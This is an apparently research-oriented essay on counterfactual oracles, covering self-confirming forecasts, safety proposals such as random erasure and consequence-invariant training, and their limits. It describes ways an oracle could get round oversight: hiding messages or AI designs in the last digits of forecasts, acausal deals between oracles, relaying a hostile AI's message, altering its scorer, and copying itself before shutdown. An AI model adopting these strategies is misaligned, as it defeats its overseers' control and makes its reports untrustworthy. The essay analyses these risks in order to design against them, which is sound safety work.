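Alice can decide not to ask again, but she can't make that decision for everybody else. A commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market. Unless the groups coordinate their erasures, each oracle learns from rounds in which its own answer did not affect the market but the other oracles' answers did. Dai was inclined to agree but asked for a specific example.

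Suppose Alice and Bob each have an oracle that forecasts how the bank will do, and each of them independently hides a random one in 1,000 of their oracle's answers. Depositors react to whatever forecast they see. When Alice's forecast is hidden, they still see Bob's 999 times out of 1,000. Alice's oracle therefore learns how the bank does after depositors see Bob's forecast, and Bob's oracle likewise learns how it does after they see Alice's.

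If both oracles start by answering 70%, the bank fails about 71.8% of the time in the rounds they learn from. Both then move to 71.8%, which raises the failure rate again, and they eventually settle just below 90%. If they start at 50%, they settle at about 10%. A single counterfactual oracle would answer 30% in either case.

Each oracle, considered alone, has no incentive to steer the bank and meets Dai's requirement of independent labelling. The two oracles together produce a self-confirming forecast, and their starting point determines which one.

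Alice could score her oracle only when both coins call for an erasure, but this happens once in a million rounds. With ten independent oracles, all ten erasures would coincide once in 10³⁰ rounds. A shared coin solves this problem by hiding every forecast at once. Each oracle then learns from one round in a thousand, when no other oracle is influencing the bank. Alice's oracle and the other oracle would both learn to answer 30%.

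The operators would have to agree on the random source, how to use it, and when to hide forecasts. Depositors would still remember last week's forecasts if only today's were hidden, so an erasure has to start early enough, and last long enough, that no forecast is still affecting the outcome. Each operator would also be tempted to cheat, because the only company still publishing forecasts during a blackout would have the whole market to itself. All the other oracles would then learn to predict a world in which people read that company's forecasts. An agreement also can't cover an oracle that its owner has kept secret.

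### Messages from a future AI

A commenter in the contest discussion raised a problem that could arise when researchers use an oracle to learn what they will have discovered a year from now. They ask it to predict the report they will write at the end of the year if an erasure hides the prediction from them. If there is no erasure, they read the predicted report immediately and save themselves a year's work.

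Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI takes over during that year. If it does, it can write the report, and it might include instructions that look like a research result but lead whoever follows them to build the same AI. Nobody in that AI's world will read the oracle's prediction, but people in the world without an erasure will. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy may then deliver the AI's message to them by correctly predicting what the report will say.

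If the oracle picks a report at random according to its probabilities, the readers have a 1% chance of getting the hostile one. Asking for the most likely report could be worse. Human researchers might write any of an enormous number of texts, so even the most likely one might have a probability of only one in a million. To get the oracle to reproduce its message, a hostile AI could write whatever text is easiest to predict. That text could then have a probability of nearly 1%, ten thousand times as high as any human report.

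Dai lists a similar danger that doesn't require a written report. A hostile agent, such as an AI or an unfriendly government, may gain control of the oracle's training data or reward. If the oracle expects this, it may give answers that help the agent at the expense of the oracle's current user. For example, the agent could make a company's profit match the oracle's prediction exactly if the prediction's last few digits contained a useful message.

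### Why would the AI bother?

The hostile AI gets no benefit in its own world from sending the message. It has to spend effort writing the report, and perhaps keeping the scoring system running, for the sake of a world in which the erasure never happened. Whether it would do this depends on how it makes decisions.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a problem with the same structure. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega is asking for the money, and you will never play again.

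Paying now just loses you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

on average, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

| | Counterfactual mugging | Message from a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random event | The coin lands tails | An erasure hides the oracle's answer |
| Who pays | You | The hostile AI that arises after the erasure |
| Cost | $100 | Writing a message that brings no benefit in this world |
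| Gain in the other branch | $10,000 | People build the same AI, or build it sooner |
| Who predicts the payment | Omega | The oracle |

The answer depends on the agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent using causal decision theory refuses to pay, because it considers only what its action causes, and paying after tails cannot affect what happens after heads. An agent using updateless decision theory pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before the toss.

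*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as equivalent to a card game. A player receives a high or low card and may show it to her opponent. If she always shows low cards, the opponent will know that any card she hides is high. To keep high cards secret, she must sometimes hide a low card even when showing it would help her. A player using updateless decision theory can do this, but the theory only makes sense if an earlier version of her could have foreseen every possible situation. A hostile AI created months after an erasure had no earlier version at the time of the coin toss, so it would have to choose the policy it would have wanted if it had existed then.

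The hostile AI has much better odds than Nesov's player. If one answer in a thousand is erased, the AI's policy means a loss in one case out of a thousand and can bring a gain in the other 999. If the message works whenever people read it, the policy is worthwhile as long as the gain is more than 1/999 of the loss. An AI that controls the world loses very little by writing a report, so even a slight concern for the branch where people read the answer might be enough. Rare erasures make an oracle more useful to Alice, but they also make the policy more attractive to the AI.

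A reply to Nesov described a hypothetical second being, No-mega, that pays $10,000 only to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if meeting Omega is likely enough compared with meeting No-mega. This gives some reason to doubt that an AI would spend resources on branches it knows little about. That reason is weaker in the oracle's case, because the AI could find records of the oracle, the erasure and the question, and learn from them exactly what it stood to gain.

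### Passing the message further back

One message could lead to another. Suppose an oracle forecasts two days ahead, and a hostile AI will appear in one day. If the oracle passes on the AI's message, people may build the AI today. A second oracle, which also forecasts two days ahead but answered its question yesterday, now has the AI within its range and may pass on another message. If enough oracles have overlapping ranges, the AI could arrive years or decades earlier. Participants in the discussion called this a bucket chain.

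Each step has to bring the AI into existence within the previous oracle's range, because nothing that happens after an oracle gets its score can affect that score. The chain also needs a hostile AI to start it. It can make a disaster happen sooner, but not create one in a future that would otherwise have been safe. (Deals between oracles, discussed below, could remove this limit.)

Using only short-range oracles makes a chain harder to sustain. If an oracle forecasts ten minutes ahead, a hostile AI would have to emerge and take control of the relevant outcome within ten minutes. A single gap breaks the chain: if no oracle's range covers a particular date, messages can't travel back past it. But a gap requires worldwide coordination and only protects people who live before it. Today's safety would depend on whether operators obey the rule years from now, when a longer range would give them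 an advantage over their competitors.

A less restrictive version applies only after erasures. If an oracle has a range of N days, its operators stop using all oracles for N days after an erasure. The world it forecasts then contains no later oracles, so no chain can reach it. Because erasures are rare, operators could buy insurance to compensate their customers for the lost forecasts. The commenter who first raised the problem considered this a big improvement. However, it works only if other operators stop too, and it doesn't block a message from a hostile AI that people build without any oracle's help. Another participant thought people in the counterfactual world might have enough power to halt advanced AI research after an erasure, which would address the problem of hostile AIs. That would be very expensive, and the oracle would then be forecasting a world in which this research had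 stopped.

Armstrong also considered guarding the oracles. If a takeover seemed imminent, the guards would shut the oracles down and cancel their rewards. A hostile AI would then have to defeat the guards before it could offer the oracles anything. Guarding the oracles might be easier than containing the AI itself, since people can design the shutdown system before the AI exists, but it only helps if they notice the takeover in time.

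### Shorter answers and noisier answers

A hostile AI can do less with a short answer, such as a yes or no, than with a page of text, which has room for a computer program. But one bit can be enough for some questions. For example, the readers might ask which of two policies to adopt when only one of them would prevent the AI's takeover.

Short, safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which messages of up to five bits are safe, but Alice's question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a ten-bit reply. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. But if neither oracle is scored until both have answered, they may work together to produce a dangerous ten-bit answer. The safe procedure is to check and reward the first half before asking for the second, which limits Alice to questions whose parts can be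 checked separately.

Bengio and colleagues suggest another precaution for queries that assume nobody sees the output. A second copy of their Scientist AI would assess whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm, without changing the answer. This could catch obvious instructions for building a hostile AI. But the second copy has to predict what would happen if people read the answer, and it may miss a hidden message that the first copy also missed.

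A commenter proposed borrowing from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The publisher adds random noise to each statistic so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. The same technique can limit a hostile AI's influence on an answer.

Suppose the oracle privately generates 100 predicted reports, and hostile AIs wrote ten of them. A simple program counts how many sound panicked, adds noise to the count, and shows Alice only the result. If changing one report can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.01, then changing all ten can multiply it by at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10, so the AIs have very little influence over what Alice sees.

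But she also learns very little. With Laplace noise, the usual type, this level of protection requires an average error of about 100, and the true count is between 0 and 100. If Alice allows the ten reports to double the probability of a result, which corresponds to one bit of influence, the average error falls to about 14. Generating more reports doesn't help, because the number of hostile ones grows in proportion. Reducing the hostile share would help. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the average error with one bit of influence would be about 1.4 in a count of 100.

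The method therefore works best for simple statistics in worlds where takeovers are rare, and Alice needs an upper limit on how often they happen. It isn't suited to predicting a complete research report, because enough noise to protect the reader would scramble the text. Dai objected that the method would rule out all the questions he had entered in the contest.

A yes-or-no question about a probability can limit the influence without added noise. Suppose hostile AIs appear in 1% of erased worlds, and Alice asks whether a line of research has more than a 20% chance of success. If the oracle answers yes, the chance in worlds without a takeover is at least 19.2%, and if it answers no, the chance is at most 20.2%. The AIs can affect the answer only when the true figure is close to the threshold. The commenter who gave a similar example estimated that each such answer could at most double the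 chance of a takeover before the next question. In the worst case, 1% becomes 64% after six questions, and after seven the limit no longer guarantees anything.

### Deals between oracles

Two counterfactual oracles might be able to bring a hostile AI into existence even if no future hostile AI starts the process. Each oracle could hide the design for an AI in the least significant digits of its forecast. The AI built from each oracle's design would arrange events so that the other oracle got a perfect score.

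The oracles don't need to communicate. Each would do its part because it predicts that the other will, an arrangement known as acausal trade. Under the erasure design, an oracle gets its reward only when nobody reads its own answer, and in 999 of every 1,000 such rounds, people read the other oracle's answer. Each oracle can therefore help the other without giving up any reward.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only the causal consequences of their predictions and treat everything else as fixed, from acausal ones. Two causal oracles won't make this trade with each other, but Armstrong showed that making your own oracle causal isn't enough if someone else's is acausal.

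Suppose the second oracle commits to hiding an AI design in its answer, and the first oracle can tell this from the second's code. In 999 of every 1,000 rounds in which an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people will build the AI the second oracle designed, and that AI will reward the first oracle only if the first oracle also hid a design. An honest answer scores best only in the remaining round. The first oracle therefore hides a design, purely because of what it expects to happen after an erasure.

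A commenter described a simpler way for an oracle to go wrong. The oracle might reason that if it gives a dangerous answer, similar oracles before it probably did the same, and one of them may already have escaped and be about to free the others. Giving a dangerous answer would then raise the oracle's estimate of the chance that it will be freed before the episode ends, although the answer doesn't cause this. Treating the answer as an intervention, do(answer = x), prevents this mistake, but it doesn't prevent the trade with an oracle that has already committed itself.

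Even oracles that only run simulations might produce a similar result. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. The share-price oracle might output numbers that encode a hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people build this AI, and it manipulates harvests so that the yields encode the same AI. The crop oracle reports those yields. In the share-price oracle's simulation, people build the AI from them, and it manipulates share prices in the same way. Each forecast is then correct for the world its oracle simulated, and neither oracle has tried to gain anything. The two forecasts are self-consistent, like the 90% forecasts of Alice's and Bob's oracles, but they require vastly more capable systems.

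### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's proposed solution is an oracle that decides in two steps. First, it assumes it will output some harmless default, such as a blank page, and that every copy or simulation of it will do the same. It works out how everyone else, including the other oracles, would behave in that case. Then it treats their behaviour as fixed and chooses its own best answer by causal reasoning.

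In the example with two oracles, the first begins by assuming that it will output a blank page. The second then has no trading partner and no reason to hide a design, so the first predicts that it will be honest. Given that prediction, the first gets its best score by being honest too, so the trade never starts.

This works only if the other oracle would respond to a refusal. If the other oracle always hid a design, whatever anyone else did, it would still be worthwhile for Armstrong's oracle to do the same in the second step. Other systems would therefore have a reason to pretend their behaviour was fixed. Armstrong's oracle would have to recognise this pretence, and also notice if somebody had built the other oracle to be inflexible for this purpose.

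The same limitation applies to messages from a future AI. If the AI writes a message only because it expects the oracle to pass the message on, it has no reason to write under the assumption of a blank page. If it writes the message anyway, perhaps in case some other oracle passes it on, an accurate prediction of the report still contains the message.

The oracle must also know which oracle it is. If it thinks it might be any of several copies, even causal reasoning can lead it to choose the policy that is best for all of them, which makes the trade possible again. Armstrong suggested telling it that it is the oracle in this box, answering this question at this time. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle and give the simulation the same instructions. Armstrong replied that the oracle should assign zero probability to being in such a simulation, but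 the commenter doubted that ordinary training on questions and answers could produce a system that did this.

Armstrong stresses that his rule is a poor way to make decisions in general. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. An agent following his rule betrays even an exact copy of itself, so both copies do worse than if they had cooperated. If the agent could design a successor, it would try to leave the rule out, so developers would have to make sure that neither training nor the oracle itself removed the rule.

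## Can training produce an oracle with no stake in its answers?

The reward formula for a counterfactual oracle determines which answers earn a score, but not what a model trained on those scores will pursue. Training changes a network gradually until it scores well, and a network can score well for reasons its developers didn't intend. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that normally lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward had been correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward.

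Dai lists *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a model to pursue what its training rewards, among the dangers that counterfactual oracles leave unresolved. The developers want a model whose only goal is to minimise its loss on the current question, on the assumption that an erasure will hide its answer, but training may produce a model with a different goal.

### Models that training can't tell apart

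Suppose the oracle has to forecast whether a bank will fail, and the label is 1 if it does. The discussion under Dai's post distinguished three models that training might produce:

- One minimises the *recorded* loss. If it could reach the scoring program, it would write a zero there.
- One minimises the *actual* gap between its answer and the label. It would leave the scoring program alone, but after answering 90% it would have a reason to make the bank fail.
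- One minimises the actual gap as if nothing it did could change the label. It would have no reason to do either.

The developers want the last of these, which Dai considered unnatural. But as long as the box is secure, all three give the same answers and get the same scores, so training can't select among them. Training also wouldn't correct a model that broke into the scorer and recorded a loss of zero, because there would be nothing to adjust. To tell the models apart, developers would need some way to examine their internal workings.

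### What if the scorer or the shutdown fails?

One critic of Armstrong's design thought that it only moved the difficulty to securing the scorer and the shutdown. The design assumes that both are secure, which makes manipulation impossible almost by definition, but nobody has shown how to build them to withstand a very capable AI. A share-price oracle might get its best score by altering the scorer so that it always recorded a match, and people couldn't check for this because the design forbids them to look at erased answers. The oracle also has to run for a while before the shutdown, and it might use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

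Another participant replied that all of AI safety pits careful engineering against a very capable system. The critic wanted a proposal that used an explanation of why manipulation happens to make the system less likely to work against its designers. The reply was that a system learns to manipulate when its output can influence its training signal, and that independent labelling and a simple scoring formula prevent that influence.

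A simple formula makes the scorer easier to protect, because a program that subtracts one number from another has fewer weaknesses than a human judge. But a model that minimises its recorded loss would still have an incentive to attack any that remain.

A different critic worried that an untrained oracle might by chance produce a message that persuades somebody to release it, because it may choose its answers more or less at random and people read nearly all of them. The reply was that nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages and that it would almost never find one by chance. This seems right. Even if a trillion different 1,000-bit messages would work, a randomly chosen 1,000-bit message would succeed only about once in 10²⁸⁹ attempts.

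The same exchange also revealed that a reward of zero in published rounds still acts as feedback to the oracle. Zero is the highest possible quadratic score, so a learning algorithm that learns from those zeros will treat every published answer as perfect. Developers can avoid this by skipping the update in published rounds.

### Caring about later questions

Armstrong's design needs a *myopic* oracle, one that optimizes only for its score in the current episode. Whether training produces one depends partly on the learning algorithm.

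A commenter on Dai's post described an algorithm that appears to reward only the current episode. After each episode, it keeps the model if the model succeeded and replaces it with a random one if it failed. Suppose 99% of the random models are honest and succeed 90% of the time. The other 1% are steering models, which use their published answers to make later questions easier and so succeed 99% of the time. An honest model lasts 10 episodes on average, and a steering model lasts 100. Over a long run, a steering model is therefore in use about 9% of the time, even though only 1% of the random models are steering models.

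By contrast, gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, estimates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss in the current episode, then changes the parameters to reduce that loss. If a model's answers worsen its current score but lead to easier questions later, the update makes such answers less likely. The participant who had described the other algorithm came to agree, but thought the problem might still arise with evolutionary methods. Developers can also cause it by training many models in parallel and keeping those that do best over many episodes.

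Someone else objected that gradient descent may find models that care about more than one episode more easily than models that care about only one. An agent that has learned to plan for rewards a few steps ahead might keep planning past the point where its developers consider the episode over. The reply was that a counterfactual oracle doesn't need to plan over several steps, and that training would gradually reduce any parameter that made it farsighted.

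That reply works only if farsightedness raises the oracle's training loss, and the increase could be tiny. An oracle could serve a later goal by hiding a message in the last digits of its forecasts. If a bank has a 30% chance of failing, the expected quadratic loss is 0.21, and changing the forecast to 30.01% adds only 0.00000001. In principle gradient descent would remove even an error this small, but random variation in which banks fail would hide it for a very long time.

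A myopic oracle, which cares only about its own score on the current question, could still have a reason to create copies of itself. Suppose it could cause 999 copies to run, each almost certain to get a perfect score. If it couldn't tell which of the thousand it was, it would estimate its own chance of a perfect score at nearly 99.9%. Training would penalise creating copies if it happened in a training episode, so participants in the discussion classed it as another inner alignment problem.

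### Wrong labels and imperfect predictions

Some of the other dangers on Dai's list could arise even if the oracle pursued exactly what its developers intended. One is distribution shift, a change in the world that online learning is meant to handle but can be slow to adjust to. If the system randomly erases one answer in 1,000 and the oracle needs 50 scored examples to recover from a change in the banking system, people will read about 50,000 answers in the meantime. If each score takes a year to arrive, they will read even more.

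Another danger, which Dai lists under the name "benign induction", is that the oracle might conclude that it is probably in a simulation. It might also expect the people or aliens running the simulation to change its labels at some point. Suppose the oracle thinks there is a 90% chance that today's label comes from such operators, who will record that the bank failed. Otherwise the bank has a 30% chance of failing. The forecast with the best expected score is then

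0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 30% = 93%.

An oracle in the real world has the same evidence, so it would also answer 93%, and real depositors would read it. If the oracle wrote pages of text instead, the imagined operators could choose labels that led it to write whatever would help them take over. Erasures don't prevent this, because the operators change the label itself. Past data can't rule it out, because the oracle would expect to have seen the same labels whether it was in the real world or the imagined one. It is unclear whether a trained network would ever reason like this.

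Dai also asks whether an oracle's predictions are safe if they are only approximately right. An oracle used to predict what a researcher would write might, at best, write like someone with the researcher's knowledge and style but different values. If the prediction were scored by how many words match, this difference would barely lower the score.

### Many oracles fit the same data

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, mainly considers an oracle trained on historical data. The oracle's predictions had no effect on the events in that data, so the data can't determine how the oracle will behave once people read them.

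Take the bank that fails with probability 30% if depositors see no forecast, and whose self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Four models could have identical records on historical data and still give different answers about this bank:

| What the model has learned to do | Its forecast for the bank |
|---|---|
| Predict a world in which nobody reads the forecast | 30% |
| Predict the real world and report an honest estimate | 10%, 60% or 90% |
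| Predict the real world and report whatever gets the best quadratic score | 100% |
| Get the best total score over all its questions | Depends on what people would ask next |

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They argue that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind, which it doesn't always do. Someone who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows that the fight is imaginary, but might still choose an answer to impress their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its forecast, and adjust the description to influence the people who do read it in the real world.

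How an oracle would benefit from influencing future questions depends on its goal. If its goal were to maximise total accuracy, it would benefit from a rapid stream of easy questions. If its goal were to minimise total error, it would do best if people stopped asking questions, because each answer can only add to the total. It would accept an extra loss of 0.05 today to stop Alice from asking about the bank tomorrow, because answering her would add 0.21 to its loss on average.

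An oracle might also try to make its old forecasts come true. Historical data offer no opportunity to do this, so they can't distinguish an oracle that tries to make the best forecast now from one that wants its forecast to come true.

Random erasure provides some of the missing evidence, because it scores the oracle in a world where people usually read its forecasts. For this bank, answering 100% would give an expected loss of 0.70 in erased rounds, compared with 0.21 for answering 30%. The self-consistent forecasts would also score worse than 30%. Training on erased rounds selects against the second and third models in the table. It is less effective against the fourth, which can distort its answers so slightly that the loss barely changes.

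Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle safer if it doesn't realise that it can affect the real world. But it would be hard to hide this influence from a capable model, which might infer it just from the fact that machines can make predictions. It is easier to train an oracle that knows about its influence but has learned to predict a different world.

They are more hopeful about two other properties. They think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default. They also give a reason why training might favour honest reports over reports chosen to maximise a score. Both policies require the model to estimate the probabilities, but maximising the score also requires it to calculate what to report. This extra calculation doesn't improve the score on the training data, because under a proper scoring rule the honest report already gets the best score. This is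 only an argument from simplicity, and they don't claim that it settles what a network will learn. They think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default and know of no way to make it more likely.

### Consequence-invariant training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* tries to address this problem by restricting what training can reward. It calls a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas this approach is meant to make the system unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

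Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of records. Together with a prior, these records determine the correct Bayesian probability for each question, and the loss measures how far the predictor's answers are from those probabilities. Training is *consequence-invariant* if no part of it favours or penalises a predictor because of the effects of using its answers, whether developers observe, predict or want those effects. This condition applies to the loss, the update rule, and the choice of which version of the model to keep.

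Developers could easily break this rule by accident. They normally save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. Suppose three checkpoints are equally accurate on the historical records, and the developers test each on a large group of banks like the one in the table. The first announces 10%, the second 60% and the third 100%. Their average losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.054. Choosing the lowest loss would select the checkpoint that causes bank runs, even though none of the three had the goal of influencing events. Under consequence-invariant training, developers must compare checkpoints on the fixed records rather than by the error measured after deployment.

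The rule also forbids selecting a predictor for the *good* effects of its answers, because that would also reward it for steering events. A separate guardrail is meant to prevent harm. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of an answer, treating the release of that answer as an intervention. Developers may also add observations from after deployment to the records for a later training run, but not to those for the current one.

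Random erasure has a similar effect within each scored round. But Armstrong's oracle keeps learning while people use it, so an answer they read in March could affect the event that determines its score in June. Fixing the records in advance prevents this within a training run, but it gives up the advantage of online learning.

The paper also gives a mathematical definition based on symmetry. Imagine relabelling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. Let σ be such a relabelling, Q_t the predictor after t training steps, and ν the training process, which is partly random. Training is consequence-invariant if

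ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

for every such σ. In other words, relabelling the futures doesn't change how likely each update is.

One of the paper's examples shows what this kind of symmetry would prevent if the predictor itself had it. A marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance that it moves right is whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is self-consistent, so an ordinary predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them.

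Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, so a symmetric predictor that announces 75% at position 3 has to announce 25% at position −3. It therefore can't guide the marker to position 5 from everywhere, because it would have to push right from both places. It can still guide the marker to position 0, since pushing towards the middle from both sides is symmetric. The symmetry protects only against steering towards outcomes that have a mirror image elsewhere.

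The paper requires this symmetry of the training process but not of every predictor the process produces, because an imperfect predictor's errors will usually break it. The paper notes that the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour. Exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the rule in words is also unresolved.

### Dangerous predictors by accident

Training that never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper argues that this is very unlikely when the harm would require many coordinated errors.

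In its design, a guardrail checks each answer before release by having the predictor estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm by a set amount or more, where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). To carry out a long harmful plan, the predictor would therefore have to underestimate the danger many times, in a pattern that kept the plan going.

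The paper calls a predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit the designers chose, compared with withholding every answer. If the limit were 0.7, a predictor that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2% would just exceed it. This calculation uses the correct Bayesian probabilities, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own danger.

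One example in the paper is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the chatbot can cause severe harm only if the predictor makes 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make all 10,000 errors.

The paper calls this number illustrative, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the result could be very different. If 1% of predictors had a single blind spot about flattery that caused all 10,000 errors, then 1% of predictors would be dangerous.

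### The bound

The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It divides predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in the same band are about equally accurate overall. It then uses two quantities:

- **R_shell** describes predictors before training, when their parameters are random. In each loss band, some fraction of these predictors is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of those fractions.
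- **C_bad** describes what training does to those fractions. It is a limit on how many times larger the dangerous fraction of any band can become at any point in training.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Suppose there are three bands and we look at one step of training, which is also where the dangerous fractions grow most:

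| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Dangerous at this step, per billion | Increase | Share of trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 20 | 20 times | 70% |
| Middle | 5 | 50 | 10 times | 25% |
| High | 10 | 10 | None | 5% |

Here R_shell is 10 in a billion and C_bad is 20, so the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 200 in a billion, or one in 5 million. The actual probability is

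0.7 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 10 = 27 in a billion.

The bound is higher because it combines the worst starting fraction with the worst increase, even though they occur in different bands.

Before training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and therefore on average across the bands.

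It is hard to show that the product is small. The theorem assumes that training reaches only predictors that random initialisation could also have produced. With a finite number of bands, this guarantees that some finite C_bad exists, because no fraction can exceed 1. But if C_bad were 100 million in this example, the bound would be 1 and the theorem would rule nothing out.

### What the paper proves and what it argues

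The paper proves the bound from its assumptions and proves that the exact Bayesian predictor is consequence-invariant. It argues that R_shell and C_bad are small for the harms it considers, but doesn't prove this for any specific case.

The argument about R_shell comes from geometry. Suppose a predictor answers a million questions, and 10,000 of them matter for a particular harm. Treat its errors as an arrow in a space with a million dimensions. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10,000 questions account for 1% of its squared length on average. By one of the paper's formulas, the chance that they account for at least 10% is below

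exp(−72,000), or less than 1 in 10³¹⁰⁰⁰.

However, a neural network reuses the same internal features for many questions instead of learning each answer separately, so its errors tend to occur together, as with the blind spot about flattery. The paper acknowledges that its estimate becomes weaker if harmful errors lie in directions that many predictors share and that barely affect the loss.

On C_bad, the paper argues that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them if they happened to share a property it responds to, such as gradient size. The paper argues that such accidental correlations are probably limited, and suggests testing whether these properties predict which models have some stand-in for dangerous behaviour. If they predict it well, C_bad might be large.

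Developers can't calculate either factor directly, but they could search for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would show that R_shell is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. The low-loss bands would be especially hard to sample, because a network with random parameters almost never predicts well. The paper reports no experiments to support its theoretical case.

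Even a perfect Bayesian predictor isn't automatically safe. The paper has to assume that its guardrail would keep the total risk below the limit, because many small risks can add up. For example, if a thousand answers each added 0.001 to the log-odds of harm, a 1% risk would become about 2.7%.

The paper also responds to hypotheses like Dai's simulation. If the evidence led an honest predictor to suspect that a hostile agent was behind its data, the predictor should also expect that agent to cause harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This works only if the harm the designers specified includes what the agent would do.

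The safety argument covers only dangerous goals or patterns of behaviour in the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or cases where somebody has chosen the prior or the data so that correct answers lead to harm.

*Latent knowledge*, meaning information inside a model that its answers don't reveal, is another limit. The design has the predictor support its answers with explanatory statements and give a probability for each, which should expose plans it can put into words. The paper accepts that the predictor might also have beliefs it can't express this way, so this only partly solves the problem.

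Finally, the guarantee covers only a single predictor. The paper leaves open whether several predictors would remain safe if they interacted. They might together settle on a self-confirming forecast, as Alice's and Bob's oracles did.

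## Which questions can a counterfactual oracle usefully answer?

Even if training has worked and Alice has a counterfactual oracle that optimizes only its score on the current question, she can't ask it whatever she likes. All its scores come from rounds in which nobody read the answer, so a machine must be able to check the result of her question in those rounds. The result also has to be worth knowing in the rounds when she does read the answer.

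### What the scoring requires

The oracle's answer must not affect the measurement of the outcome. Questions about a share price or a vote count usually meet this condition. A request for the best argument for raising interest rates does not if someone scores the argument by reading it, because the oracle would then gain by writing whatever earns a high score. Human judgement can still be the outcome if the judges haven't seen the answer, as with the panel of doctors who write down their own diagnosis first.

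Somebody also has to produce the outcome after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure hides the answer.

Suppose a hospital asks about hundreds of new treatments, 15% of which would work, and the oracle can't tell which ones. When an answer is erased, the doctors test the treatment only if they rank it in the most promising tenth, and half of those work. If the scoring system counts every untested treatment as a failure, the oracle will learn to answer 5%. If the system skips untested treatments, the oracle will learn to answer 50%. To get the correct answer of 15%, the hospital has to test every treatment whose answer the coin erases, including the ones its doctors think are hopeless.

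The trials are expensive but rarely needed. If a trial costs $10 million and the coin erases one answer in 1,000, the average cost is $10,000 per question. But the hospital has to run the trial whenever the coin erases an answer, because the oracle forecasts what the doctors will actually do, regardless of what they have promised.

The scoring system must also survive the event the oracle is asked about. In an entry to Armstrong's contest, Dai warned that an oracle can't predict disasters severe enough to disable it or its scoring system, so it might give people a false sense of security. Suppose there is a 3% chance of nuclear war this year, and a two-in-three chance that such a war would destroy the scoring system. War then destroys the scoring system in 2% of possible futures, so the oracle gets a score in only 98%. War happens in 1% of all futures without destroying the system, so the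 oracle answers 1/98, or about 1%, instead of 3%.

### Outcomes that survive being read

The outcome should also not depend much on whether people read the answer. Sometimes Alice can meet this condition by asking a less detailed question. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if the best answer when the oracle gives no reply is still the best answer after it replies. Suppose an election favourite has a 60% chance of winning if nobody sees a forecast, and publishing the forecast lowers this to 52% because some of her supporters stay at home. The favourite is still the most likely winner, so Alice can safely ask who will win, but she can't rely on the probability.

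The worst questions are those where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely. If Alice asks which of a thousand small companies will have the largest rise in share price this week, and investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, almost any answer could come true.

Another approach is to ask what will happen if people respond in a particular way. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections may lead the authorities to impose social distancing, which then keeps infections low. Let Y be the number of infections and A the authorities' decision. The question is *forecast-invariant* if

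P(Y | A, do(answer = p)) = P(Y | A)

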